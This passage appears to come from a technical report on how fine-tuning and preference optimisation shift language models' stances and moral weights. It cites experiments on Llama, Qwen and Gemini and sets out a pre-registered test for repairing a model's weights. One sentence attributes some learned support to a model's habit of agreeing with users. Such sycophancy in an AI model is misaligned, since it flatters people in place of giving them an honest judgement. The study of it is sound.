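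In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through both stages. They repeatedly asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly. Training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, with most of the change in the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, raised the model's probability of a supportive answer by 15 points. These changes matched the data, since 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions,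 not to teach values.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation with standard datasets causes little or no further change. Their figures fit this better for abortion than for climate change. No stance on abortion moved by more than 13 points, but support for action on climate change rose by 20 points with the PPO algorithm and by 27 with SimPO.

They attribute the generally small changes to the data, where the preferred and rejected answers usually differ in style but not in stance. To test this, they created pairs of answers that took opposite sides. Training the model to prefer the supportive answers on immigration raised its support by 53 points with DPO and 15 with SimPO, but had no effect with PPO. PPO penalises departures from the starting model, and a weaker penalty allowed more change. The choice of algorithm can therefore determine whether corrective data has any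 effect.

A change in stance does not by itself show a change in priorities, however. The shift towards neutral answers after training on WildChat may reflect a reluctance to take sides, which is closer to a loss of decisiveness. The supportive answers learned from Alpaca may partly reflect a habit of agreeing, like the affirming tendency Huang measured. Only cases that vary the considerations separately could show whether the weight given to any of them had changed.

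Google DeepMind's interpretability team also found in 2026 that supervised fine-tuning is a promising place to intervene. After only this stage, the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash performed remarkably similarly to the finished products on safety tests. The team limits this conclusion to Gemini. Google DeepMind wrote in a follow-up post that filtering out the examples that show the unwanted behaviour, the obvious repair, often works surprisingly poorly.

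Repeating post-training can also change how decisive the model is, how it interprets cases and its threshold, as the updates to Sunkavalli's essay graders did. A developer who repeats it to correct one weight therefore has to check everything else again.

### A test for any repair

Whatever the method, the developer should decide in advance which verdicts should change and which should stay the same. The table applies this to the model with swapped weights, which the developer wants to restore to −1.5 + 2H + 1D.

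| What to test | Expected result | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that should change | The model condemns the act that is only harmful and acquits the one that is only disloyal | The repair is too weak or has changed the wrong thing |
| Cases that should not change | The model still acquits the innocent act and condemns the one that is both harmful and disloyal | The repair has gone too far or moved the threshold |
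| Factual questions | The model still recognises who was harmed and whether anyone was disloyal | The repair has damaged the model's reading of the case |
| A refitted fingerprint | The intercept and both weights are close to their targets | The verdicts are right on the test cases for the wrong reason |

The fingerprint also shows what remains to be fixed. If the repaired model follows −0.5 + 2H + 1D, its weights on H and D are right, but it still condemns harmless disloyalty. More training on priorities would be a mistake, because subtracting 1 from every score completes the repair.

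Ji proposes useful rules for such a test. The developer records the change and its predicted effects before scoring new cases, and compares the change with random changes of the same size. A choice counts as changed only if the model picks the same option when the order of the options is reversed. Accuracy on each control may fall by no more than five percentage points.

The test has to be large enough to rule out a bigger fall in accuracy, as with Kaplan's equivalence bound. If true accuracy is 95% before and after the repair, and errors in the two rounds are independent, the developer needs about 235 cases per control for an 80% chance of ruling out a five-point fall at the 5% level. For reasoning models, the test should include a round with reasoning turned off, because reasoning hid most of the drift in Kaplan's experiments. The developer should also repeat the test after any later training,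 in case the model has returned to its old behaviour.

### When the reading is at fault

Changing the weights cannrepair a misread case. Suppose Ji's edited model compares a pledge to help three people with an unpromised workshop for eight in room 2. It misreads the room number as the number of people the workshop would help, so it scores the pledge 7.5 and the workshop 2, and keeps the pledge. To reverse this choice, the pledge's weight would have to fall below −1, and the model would then break pledges even when both options helped the same number of people.

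The developer can check for a misreading by asking factual questions in a separate conversation, then stating the missing fact in the case and asking for the verdict again. If the verdict becomes correct, the model needs help with reading, which might mean clearer case descriptions, instructions to identify the relevant facts first, or training on factual questions. In the Chinese story about the discussion platform, stating which country the platform was in might be enough. Stating a fact can also make it seem more important, as Gibson and colleagues suggest, so the developer should state an irrelevant fact in some cases as a control.

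Developers should fix a model's failure to detect a feature before they change its weights, because changing the weights to compensate creates a new fault. When the original model fails to detect disloyalty, its fitted weight for disloyalty is zero, but it still applies a weight of 1 to any disloyalty it does detect. A developer who trusts the fitted weight might train the model to weigh loyalty more heavily and raise the applied weight from 1 to 2. If a user then mentions that a harmless act was disloyal, the act scores 0.5 instead of −0.5, and the model condemns an act it would have acquitted before the change.
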